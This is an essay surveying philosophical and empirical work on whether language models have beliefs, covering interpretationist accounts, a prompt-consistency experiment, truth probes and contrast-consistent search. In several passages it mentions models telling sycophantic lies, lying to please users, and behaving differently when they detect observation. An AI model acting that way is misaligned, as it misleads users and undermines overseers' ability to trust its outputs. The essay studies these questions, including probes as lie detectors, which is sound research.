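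Schwitzgebel expects ordinary speech to avoid the question. A robot in a nursing home, for example, might usually fetch pills from a certain drawer. If somebody moves the pills while it is away, the robot will go to the old drawer at pill time, find it empty and ask whether anyone has moved them. People will naturally say that the robot thought the pills were still there, whether or not they think robots are conscious. He proposes the term belief\* for such uses, which requires the right behavioural dispositions but no experience.

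A model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, often uses the fact when another answer depends on it, and draws the obvious conclusions from it. It must also rarely deny the fact or claim not to know it, and this pattern must continue until the model receives contrary evidence. Claude Sonnet 4's reply about the seahorse emoji fits part of the pattern, since the model went on claiming that the emoji existed after failing to produce it. One reply is not enough to establish a belief\*, though, because the pattern has to hold across many questions.

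Schwitzgebel judged that the models of early 2025 mostly did not meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5's answers sometimes favoured waffles over eggs and sometimes the reverse. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, gave iron's atomic number as 27 and then as 26, and ended with the correct answer, cobalt. He thought models were already stable enough for belief\* about widely known facts, such as the capital of France. He said at the time that things were changing fast, and the models of early 2025 are now well behind the best.

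Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, introduces the similar notion of quasi-belief. A system quasi-believes something if an interpreter could appropriately read its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretationists define belief in the same words, but Chalmers uses them to define a new term and takes no position on whether quasi-belief is real belief. He notes that most philosophers don't think the right kind of behaviour is enough for belief. Quasi-belief differs slightly from belief\*, because Schwitzgebel holds that a system with only belief\* lacks something full belief requires, while a system that quasi-believes something may also fully believe it.

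Chalmers says that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A Roomba robot vacuum cleaner has quasi-beliefs about the shape of an apartment if it uses a map. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this makes the notion too weak to be informative about language models. ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, would have a quasi-desire to know more about its users. He also objects that a prompt telling a model to play a villain instantly reverses its quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions about the scene than psychological states.

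The villain example weakens the case for attributing beliefs to a model less than the case for attributing desires. A model playing a villain who plans to rob a bank in Paris may drop its usual scruples, but it will still put Paris in France, because the plan would make no sense otherwise. A better test would be to prompt the model to play someone ignorant of geography. It would then get Paris wrong, and an interpreter would have to decide whether it was pretending. With people, we decide this by seeing what they do when they stop playing or when something depends on the answer. Chalmers thinks that a core of consistent behaviour is enough for an interpreter to find many quasi-beliefs in a model, even if its answers on some subjects are too erratic for it to have any about them. He attributes quasi-beliefs to a thread of conversation, so he could also allow that the villain and the assistant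 have different quasi-beliefs.

### Whether models act stably enough

A language model that only produces sensible text might lack the behaviour that beliefs and desires explain. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) therefore asked whether models have robust dispositions to act. They found the evidence suggestive but not decisive, for two reasons.

One objection to attributing beliefs to language models was that a pure language model can only write. Goldstein and Levinstein did not think this a serious obstacle, because some models already controlled robot arms, and a person who could act only through text would still have beliefs. They also cited experiments by Mei and colleagues in which models played economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. ChatGPT-3 tended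 to make more generous offers if it had earlier played the receiver. ChatGPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as the receiver if it had earlier made offers.

Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. The models may have learned something about the other player's position, but we would also expect a system that is very sensitive to its prompt to change its behaviour in response to earlier text. That sensitivity was the other reason for doubt. Murray Shanahan and others had noted that slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any single goal. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires.

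They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and doesn't care about the poem another is writing. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different users because it is lying to some of them. Either reply could explain away too much. If every prompt created a new agent, conflicting answers to different prompts could never count against the claim that models have beliefs. The second reply is easier to test, because a model that wants to please should change its answer when the user hints at a preferred one, but not when someone only reverses the order of the options.

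When Goldstein and Levinstein published their paper in 2026, coding agents were already showing much richer behaviour, including making long plans and revising them when a test failed. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that it is natural to say such an agent has beliefs about the code. They still call the question open, because users set the agent's goals, most sessions start with no memory of earlier ones, and training, instructions and prompts may give the agent competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

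The point about goals seems weaker for belief than for desire. A plumber who goes where the office sends her still has her own view about where the leak is. Likewise, an agent told to fix a bug has to look somewhere first, and what it has read so far lets us predict where. The patchwork is a bigger problem, because an interpreter can infer an agent's beliefs from its actions only if she has some idea of what it is trying to do.

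### One number behind sixteen answers

Goldstein and Levinstein called for research on how stable models' outputs are across prompts. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder reported an experiment of this kind. They reasoned that if a model has a degree of belief in a claim, a single number should be enough to predict its answers to many differently worded questions about that claim.

They used three kinds of cases. In the medical cases, a model read a profile of a real patient from a US health survey, with details such as age, weight and smoking, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second kind, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who the werewolves are, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read descriptions of two conditions of a social science experiment and predicted which would produce the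 higher average response.

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each domain and collected 16 outputs per case, each from a separate prompt. In three, the model reported how likely it thought the event was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat unlikely". The other thirteen were yes-or-no decisions. One prompt simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. Four told the model to screen if the probability of disease was above a stated threshold, four offered a bet on the disease, and four specified how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one. The bets and relative harms matched the thresholds, so someone who cared only about the average payoff would decide the same way under all three framings.

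For each case $i$, Smolin and Wilder suppose that the model has a hidden degree of belief $z_i$ between 0 and 1. They assume that its responses $a_{i1}, \dots, a_{iJ}$ are independent of one another once $z_i$ is given:

$$P(a_{i1}, \dots, a_{iJ} \mid z_i) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} P(a_{ij} \mid z_i).$$

If we already know $z_i$ for a patient, learning that the model accepted a bet on the disease should not help us predict whether it would recommend screening. This assumes that $z_i$, a single number, accounts for every connection between the model's answers about that patient. A model that based its bets on the patient's age and its screening decisions on the patient's weight would violate this assumption, and the predictions would be poor.

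For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they relate the number to the action by

$$\operatorname{logit} P(a_{ij} = 1 \mid z_i) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z_i), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the logarithm of the odds. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. A large $\beta_j$ means that the model switches sharply from no to yes as $z_i$ rises, and $\alpha_j$ helps to fix where the switch happens. When the model states a probability as a number, they treat that number as a random draw whose average is $z_i$. These restrictions matter, because with a sufficiently flexible formula one real number could encode any behaviour whatever, and successful prediction would then say nothing about belief.

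This simplified example of the inference uses invented figures. An analyst considers only three possible values of $z$ for a patient, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and initially thinks them equally likely. In one run the model outputs a probability of disease of about 30%, and in another it selects "somewhat unlikely". From earlier patients, the analyst knows how often the model gives each response at each value of $z$. Since the responses are independent given $z$, she multiplies the two frequencies for each value, then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.36, to get the new probability of that value.

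| $z$ | Chance of stating about 30% | Chance of "somewhat unlikely" | Product | New probability of $z$ | Chance of accepting the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

She now wants to predict whether the model will accept a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not. This bet breaks even when $4z = 1 - z$, which gives $z = 0.2$, and a bet that wins $r$ points and loses 1 breaks even at $z = 1/(r+1)$. Suppose that the model switches at exactly the break-even point and that $\beta = 2$. The odds that it accepts are then $(a/b)^2$, where $a$ is the odds of disease and $b$ is the break-even odds. For $z = 0.3$, $a$ is 3/7 and $b$ is 1/4, so the odds of acceptance are $(12/7)^2$, or about 2.9, which is a probability of 0.75. She averages the last column,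 weighted by the new probabilities, and predicts acceptance with a probability of about 0.7. If the prize were only 2 points, the break-even point would rise to one third and her prediction would fall to about 0.4. She can then compare these predictions with what the model does.

Smolin and Wilder did this on a larger scale with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They fitted the formulas on some cases and tested them on others, predicting all the decisions from the probability reports and all the reports from the decisions. They scored the predictions partly by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases with different responses in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in their responses ($R^2$). Less capable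 models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general capability. The strongest models came close to following a rule of acting whenever $z$ passed a fixed threshold, while the weakest only became somewhat more likely to act as $z$ rose.

A model's bets are fairly easy to predict from many of its other bets, so Smolin and Wilder also tested the formulas on kinds of decision they had not used to fit them. They fitted the formulas on two of the three framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then did both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still ordered cases almost perfectly and had an $R^2$ of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, the predictions got considerably worse. Weaker models were also inconsistent between framings, often needing a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that did not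 mention betting. This inconsistency was largely absent in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder also fitted a version with two hidden numbers for every combination of model and domain. The second number could be, for example, the model's caution about the particular patient. This version predicted almost exactly as well as the version with one, and replacing the logit formula with a more flexible curve didn't help either. These results don't rule out a general dislike of betting, which would be the same for every patient and would only change $\alpha_j$, but they suggest that mostly one thing varied from case to case. The best models could also report it, since their single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers.

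These results partly answer the worry about instability. Sixteen prompts gave a model many chances to contradict itself, and the most capable models mostly behaved as if they had one opinion about each patient. However, the prompts did not try to talk a model out of its opinion or ask it to play a villain. They also told the model what to aim for by stating the thresholds and payoffs, so the experiment is much better evidence about belief than about desire. The prompts included the facts of each case, so the experiment did not test recall. A model that weighs up a patient's profile consistently might still be erratic about something it had to remember from training, such as which emoji exist.

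Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that these are evidence of belief. An interpretationist can't easily do both, at least for the strongest models and for questions like these. Schwitzgebel could count the results as evidence for belief\* and would still want to know whether the models have experiences.

### Thermostats and lookup tables

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold, as if it wanted the room to be warm and believed that it wasn't. If fitting such a description were enough for belief, thermostats would have beliefs, and many people would take that as a refutation of interpretationism. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

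Interpretationists like Dennett reply, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report, that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. The rule "it switches on below 18 degrees" predicts everything a thermostat does, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. The corresponding description of a language model, that it produces likely continuations of text, is much less informative. To predict whether GPT-5.6 Terra will accept a bet at 4 to 1 on whether a particular patient has the disease, we need to know how likely the model takes the disease to be.

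This reply seems to make belief depend on who is doing the predicting. Dennett considered this possibility in a passage reproduced on Lancaster University's page *The intentional stance*. He imagined super-physicists who could predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead by following every particle on Wall Street. They would never need to think of a broker as believing anything, so to them we might seem no more believers than a thermostat is. He answered that they would be missing a real pattern. A broker who expects a share to fall will sell it by phone or computer, and if both fail she may walk across the room and shout. The particles move quite differently in each case, but her belief is the same. Engineers with a model's weights are in the super-physicists' position, since they can calculate the probability of every next token. If Dennett is right, this ability doesn't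 show that the model has no beliefs.

A simple medical risk calculator is a harder case for Smolin and Wilder's method. Suppose a program uses a formula to turn a patient's age, weight and blood pressure into a probability of kidney disease, then compares it with whatever threshold the prompt implies. It would pass their test almost perfectly, because it bases every decision on one number. Wilder insists that belief requires behaviour that is not only predictable but also makes sense as that of a rational agent, but the calculator's decisions meet that requirement too. An interpretationist could accept that the calculator has a very limited sort of belief, much as Chalmers accepts that a Roomba has quasi-beliefs, or she could require a broad range of behaviour. The calculator can only compare its number with a threshold, whereas a language model can also explain its estimate, revise it when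 told of a blood test and advise the patient's family. If belief requires that range, a high score in the experiment is evidence of belief only when we already know that the system can do many other things.

Ned Block's objection applies to complex systems as well as simple ones. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he argues that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet only one might be intelligent, because different processing produces their behaviour. His example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When somebody types a sentence, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would talk as well as an intelligent person, but it only looks things up, so Block concludes that it has no intelligence. Most people would say that it has no beliefs either.

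Nobody could build such a machine. With a vocabulary of only a thousand words there are $10^{300}$ strings of a hundred words, and the observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Even if only a tiny fraction of the strings made sense, there would be too many to store. A language model's weights are minute by comparison, so it can't be producing its conversations this way. But Block's argument is about what belief and intelligence are, and a physically impossible example can still show that a definition is wrong.

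*Behaviorism and psychologism* defends the behavioural view by arguing that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. One could develop the point by asking the machine what has just happened in the street outside. Its makers filled its table of replies in advance, so it could give only an answer that would have sounded sensible on some day or other. A language model without a search tool has the same trouble with this morning's news, though it can reason about the news once somebody pastes it into the prompt. Block could respond by adding a camera to his machine and a stored reply for every possible picture. The table would become even more absurdly large, but the objection would lose its force.

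Interpretationists can also accept that the lookup table has beliefs. Schwitzgebel notes that on Dennett's view even a solid block of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it somehow always acted and reacted like a person with that belief. On Schwitzgebel's own view, the table would be at most an in-between case of belief if it had no experiences. But if Block is right, we could not settle whether a language model believes anything just by giving it more prompts. We would also have to find out how it produces its answers.

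## Belief as a representation inside the model

A woman who is asked what the capital of France is, and then where the French parliament meets, uses the same piece of information for both answers. Block's machine takes its answers from two unrelated lines in its table. Nobody could tell the two apart in conversation, but changing their internal states would reveal the difference. If a neurologist changed the state in the woman's brain that represents Paris as the capital, many of her answers would change together, and her actions might too, such as which train she takes, whereas changing one line of the machine's table would change only one reply.

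Representationalists think this difference settles which of them has the belief. On their view, a system believes that Paris is the capital of France only if it has an internal state that stands for that proposition and uses that state in the right way. This fits how we explain behaviour. We say that the woman took the train to Paris because she believed that parliament met there, and it is hard to see how her belief could have caused the trip if the belief is only a pattern that includes the trip. The view also helps explain lying. One model might call a sick patient healthy because it misjudged the case, and another because the user hoped for good news. Both write the same sentence, but only the second model has an internal state that marks the sentence as false.

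Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the project of describing AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain that researchers often pursue it by searching a model's activations for states that carry information, can be true or false, and affect what the model does. Friedman and Duede criticize this approach, while Herrmann and Levinstein defend it, partly on practical grounds. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations, and that people long attributed beliefs to one another without looking inside anyone's head. But looking inside a language model is easy, so they propose searching for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false and then uses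 the tag, along with other information, to determine what to write.

### Training a truth probe

The usual tool for this search is a probe. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes to recognise truth, and Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt their method in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* to test how well it worked.

The researcher starts with a list of statements whose truth is known, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom". Azaria and Mitchell had 6,084 of them on six subjects. She runs each statement through the language model and records the activations at its last word, because only the last word has received information from all the others. She takes them from one fairly late layer, on the assumption that a model has to work out what a sentence says before it can judge whether it is true. She then gives these numbers to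 the probe. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

$$p(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $\theta$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a single number. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. During training, a program compares $p(h)$ with the correct label, 1 for true and 0 for false, and adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to reduce the error. The language model itself does not change.

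Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they contained only two. With $\theta = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$, a statement with activations $(1.5, 1)$ gets a probability of $\sigma(2)$, or about 0.88, and one with activations $(-1, 0.5)$ gets $\sigma(-2.5)$, or about 0.08. The further an activation lies in the direction of $\theta$, the higher the probability, which is why researchers speak of a truth direction.

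Finally, the researcher tests the probe on a topic it was not trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann probed LLaMA 30b with small neural networks instead of linear probes. Their probes correctly classified about 72% of statements about animals and about 82% of statements about scientific facts, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Four criteria

A good score is not enough to show belief. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a belief-like state must meet four criteria, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

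Accuracy means that the state should mostly be right on easy questions with settled answers, where the model ought to have true beliefs. Someone interpreting an unknown language would similarly start by assuming that its speakers are right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, before turning to their views on harder ones, such as monetary policy. But on easy questions, many other properties go along with truth. A state that tracked what people commonly say would do very well on capital cities, but it would also mark "There is a seahorse emoji" as true, although no such emoji exists.

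Coherence means that the readings should fit together. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the denial as false, and it should treat "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" alike. It should also handle sentences joined by "and" or "or". A researcher can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the state should mark exactly one of those claims as true. A coherent state can still be inaccurate. One that stood for "true in *The Lord of the Rings*" could pass every test of logic and still mark false claims about the real world as true.

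A state is uniform if the same way of reading it works whatever the subject. A model might mark truths about cities along one direction in its activations and truths about numbers along another. It could be accurate and coherent about both and still fail this criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, and that they include uniformity largely because it makes a representation useful to us, since a researcher could read off what the model thinks about questions nobody can yet answer. Uniformity therefore seems more like a source of evidence for belief than a condition on it. Whether a model believes that Paris is in France should not depend on how it stores facts about numbers, but a direction that works on new subjects is less likely to be an accident of the sentences used to find it.

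Use requires the model to rely on the state when generating text. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of his uncle, who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own bad predictions. Similarly, a probe is trained to be accurate, so it will draw on anything in the activations that helps, whether or not the model relies on it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading a direction and then changing it is therefore a stronger test than doing either alone.

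To test whether a model uses a representation, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest prompting it to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. A researcher would then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model switches to the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. Such tests are harder to design for belief than for grammar. If a researcher changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should follow the word with "is" instead of "are". The expected effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model is doing, since true beliefs are as helpful for deceiving someone as for informing them. However, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites an earlier intervention that did make models more truthful, along with work suggesting that fine-tuning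 can implant false facts that behave much like genuine knowledge.

### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on labels can learn only from questions that people have already answered, and if the people were wrong it will learn their mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by relying on coherence alone. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes yes-or-no questions without the answers. For each question $q_i$, such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one version that ends in "Yes", $x_i^+$, and one that ends in "No", $x_i^-$. They run both through the model and train a probe $p$ to minimise

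$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

The squared difference penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by always giving 0.5, so the other term penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. For example, a probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. The loss is 0.25 if it gives 0.5 to both, and only 0.0001 if it gives 0.99 and 0.01.

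The two versions also differ in their last word, and a probe that only detected whether that word was "Yes" would have a very low loss. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from the activation of each one, and do the same for "No". A probe that gets every answer backwards still fits the objective as well as one that gets them all right, so in their evaluation they chose whichever reading was more accurate.

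Over ten sets of questions, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one answer. Burns and colleagues also tested a model called UnifiedQA by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. It looked as though the model represented the right answers internally and was writing wrong ones to match the prompt.

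Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the objective cannot single out knowledge. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, let $h(q_i)$ be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. The probe with $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$ has zero loss, because its two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. A probe that detects an even number of letters therefore scores as well as one that answers every question correctly. The proof shows only that such probes exist, and a linear probe may be unable to compute most of these properties. Which probe a researcher gets depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

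Farquhar and colleagues therefore gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them instead identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice, and the probes learned to predict that opinion. The activations still contained information about the review, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. Chinchilla may still have had its own view of the films, but the results show that coherence can't distinguish that view from Alice's.

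### Sentences with "not" in them

Probes trained on labelled statements had a simpler problem. Azaria and Mitchell's lists contained almost no negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On negated scientific facts, the accuracy of their probes dropped from about 82% to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. The probes tended to call a negated sentence true when it was false. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training list raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

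Contrast-consistent search did no better on these sentences, with an accuracy of 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers Levinstein and Herrmann tried, the probes had learned to detect negation. In the last layer, for instance, the probes gave sentences without "not" an average probability of 0.97 and those with it 0.04, although about half of each kind were true. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that these methods had failed to find beliefs, not that language models have none. They also concluded that a bigger list of sentences would not solve the problem, because nobody can remove every property that happens to go along with truth.

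Later work suggests that part of the problem was where and how researchers looked. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on affirmative statements were nearly perfect on those statements from the fourth layer on. The probes misclassified almost every negated statement in layers 4 to 10 but classified negated statements well in the middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann had used only layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, so their tests don't show what they would have found in the middle layers.

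The choice of training sentences matters too. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023, comparing each with a classifier that uses only the wording of a sentence. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers were 97% accurate on whether Spanish words had been translated correctly, while the wording-only classifier scored 49%. That result is hard to explain unless the activations contain something that numbers and translations have in common. But when the probes were trained only on "larger than" statements, the one for a 13-billion-parameter model got 7% of "smaller than" statements right, and the one for a 70-billion-parameter model got 55%. Presumably, a probe trained on only one of the two types can succeed by detecting whether the larger number comes first.

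### The four criteria applied

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. The title refers to attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Mendozza and Søgaard trained linear probes on single heads and on the running list of activations that each layer adds to and passes on.

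Large models did well on accuracy and on use, since pushing activations along a probe's direction reliably changed their behavior. Coherence was only moderate. On uniformity, probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

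These results are much more favourable to representationalists than those of 2023, though the significance of the finding on use depends on which behaviour changes. If pushing the model's activations along a direction only makes it write "false" where it would have written "true", the direction might encode just a choice of word. If it also changes the model's advice about whether to take an umbrella, the case for belief is much stronger. The moderate result on coherence is also a weakness, because a state that marks a sentence as true without marking its denial as false is hard to regard as an opinion about anything.

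The finding on uniformity shows that one direction can work on many subjects after training on all of them, but not that it will work on a new one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds of data, including these lies, did well on all of them. The gap between sycophancy and the rest was smaller in models that had not been through post-training, so training a model to be a chatbot seems to have moved its representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods. A truth probe trained without sycophantic lies may therefore fail to detect a kind of lie that chatbots are prone to tell.

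### Paris or New York

All these methods start from whether a statement is true. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) start instead from what guides the model's behaviour, which lets them study false beliefs as easily as true ones. They were testing a proposed indicator of consciousness that requires a system to act on its beliefs and monitor them, but they do not claim that a model that passes the test is conscious.

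They define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in the model's activations in response to a prompt. Suppose a prompt claims that the capital of France is New York and then asks what the capital is. While the model reasons, representations of both Paris and New York may appear, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues count these as competing beliefs. To find out which one an activation contains, they copy it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes about Paris, the activation scores 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. The dominance of a belief $b$ over a stretch of reasoning $g$ is the average score

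$$BD(g, b) = \frac{1}{|g| \cdot L}\sum_i \sum_{\ell} \psi(h_i^{\ell}, b),$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the activation at token $i$ and layer $\ell$, $\psi$ is its score, $|g|$ is the number of tokens and $L$ the number of layers. In practice they used only a range of middle and upper layers, and only tokens where at least one of the two answers showed up. They then subtracted the dominance of the false answer from that of the true one.

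The table gives the median difference for factual questions that the models could answer correctly when left alone. Positive numbers favour the true answer.

| What the prompt added | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
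| The false answer, credited to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Asserting a wrong answer had a large effect and merely mentioning it had little, so the measure depends on more than which words the prompt contains. An encyclopedia also shifted both models more than Reddit did, as would be expected if they were weighing evidence.

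Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then took an activation that represented the answer the model had not chosen and added it at regular intervals to the activations in the rest of the model's reasoning, stopping just before the final answer. They measured the gap between the scores the model gave to the two answers. On the factual questions, the gap moved in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The gap can shrink without changing the model's answer, so these figures don't show how often the answer changed.

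They also tested whether models could report these states. The models saw 30 examples, each labelled 1, 2 or 3 for how dominant an answer had been, but weren't told what the labels meant. The models then guessed the label for new factual questions correctly 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When the researchers inserted an activation that represented the false answer, Gemma gave that answer the highest label 47% of the time, up from 17%. Llama was close to chance on a harder task about what pronouns refer to.

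These experiments are good evidence that something in the activations helps determine the answer, as the use criterion requires. It is less clear whether that something is a belief. Representing New York is different from representing the proposition that New York is the capital of France, since somebody who thinks "surely not New York" is also representing New York. Averaging over a long stretch of reasoning reduces this problem but does not remove it. The last row of the table shows a more worrying problem. An employee told to treat a customer's word as final may write down that the capital is New York, but she will not come to believe it. In both models, this kind of instruction shifted the measure more than an encyclopedia did, which suggests that the measure partly tracks what the model is going to say.

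### Whether internal methods need behaviour

Friedman and Duede raise a general version of this worry. They distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating something as true for the purpose of acting. An engineer may think a bridge would hold but treat it as unsafe because lives depend on it. Acceptance, like belief, guides action, has to be fairly consistent and can concern any subject, but it also depends on the stakes. If only bicycles used the bridge, the engineer would stop treating it as unsafe, even if she had learned nothing new about it. Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria and still be acceptance rather than belief, and that a probe trained on true and false sentences is too crude to distinguish the two. Doing so requires observing what the system does as the stakes and the evidence vary.

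They also think internal methods are fragile because the results depend on which concepts a researcher looks for. Researchers who probed a model trained on the board game Othello got very different results when they looked for "my piece" and "your piece" than when they looked for black and white. Someone probing for truth might likewise be finding what experts believe instead.

Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience. Some weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the electric field around them. Scientists had carefully mapped how these fish respond to signals applied to the whole body. It became clear only when others watched the fish catch prey that whole-body signals were mostly for communication and that prey produced signals in one small area. Experiments with localised signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had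 missed. Friedman and Duede recommend starting the same way with language models, by varying the prompts, tools, instructions and conversation history and observing what the models do. They think internal methods have some value but can't play the main role.

The best reply starts from Herrmann and Levinstein's original reason for looking inside models, which was that models gave too little behavioural evidence because they could only output text and did no long-term planning. That is no longer true of agents, so this part of their case has weakened. But behaviour is also unreliable evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can base its response on anything in the prompt, so no prompt can reveal what the model really thinks independently of the conversation. Suppose a model calls a bridge safe when bicycles use it and unsafe when school buses do. It may be accepting something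 it does not believe, or it may have taken the mention of school buses as a hint that something is wrong with the bridge. Friedman and Duede themselves note that models may behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them.

A probe could help separate explanations that the model's answers alone do not. A researcher could train one on ordinary facts, check that it works on engineering, and then read the activations for "The bridge is safe" in both conversations. If the reading stays the same while the answer changes, the model is probably only accepting that the bridge is unsafe. If the reading also changes, the researcher could test whether good evidence, such as an inspection report, changes it back. Such a test would be difficult to design, as Friedman and Duede say, but it would use the varied situations they ask for. Their objection seems right about probes tested only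 on lists of isolated sentences, but it doesn't show that behaviour should come first in every case.

### Where the two views disagree

Interpretationists and representationalists will often agree about a particular model. Smolin and Wilder found that one number predicted the best models' reports and bets about a patient, which gives interpretationists a reason to say that those models had an opinion about the patient. A representationalist would want to find the number in the activations, but she should expect to find something like it, because sixteen separate computations would be unlikely to keep producing matching answers by coincidence.

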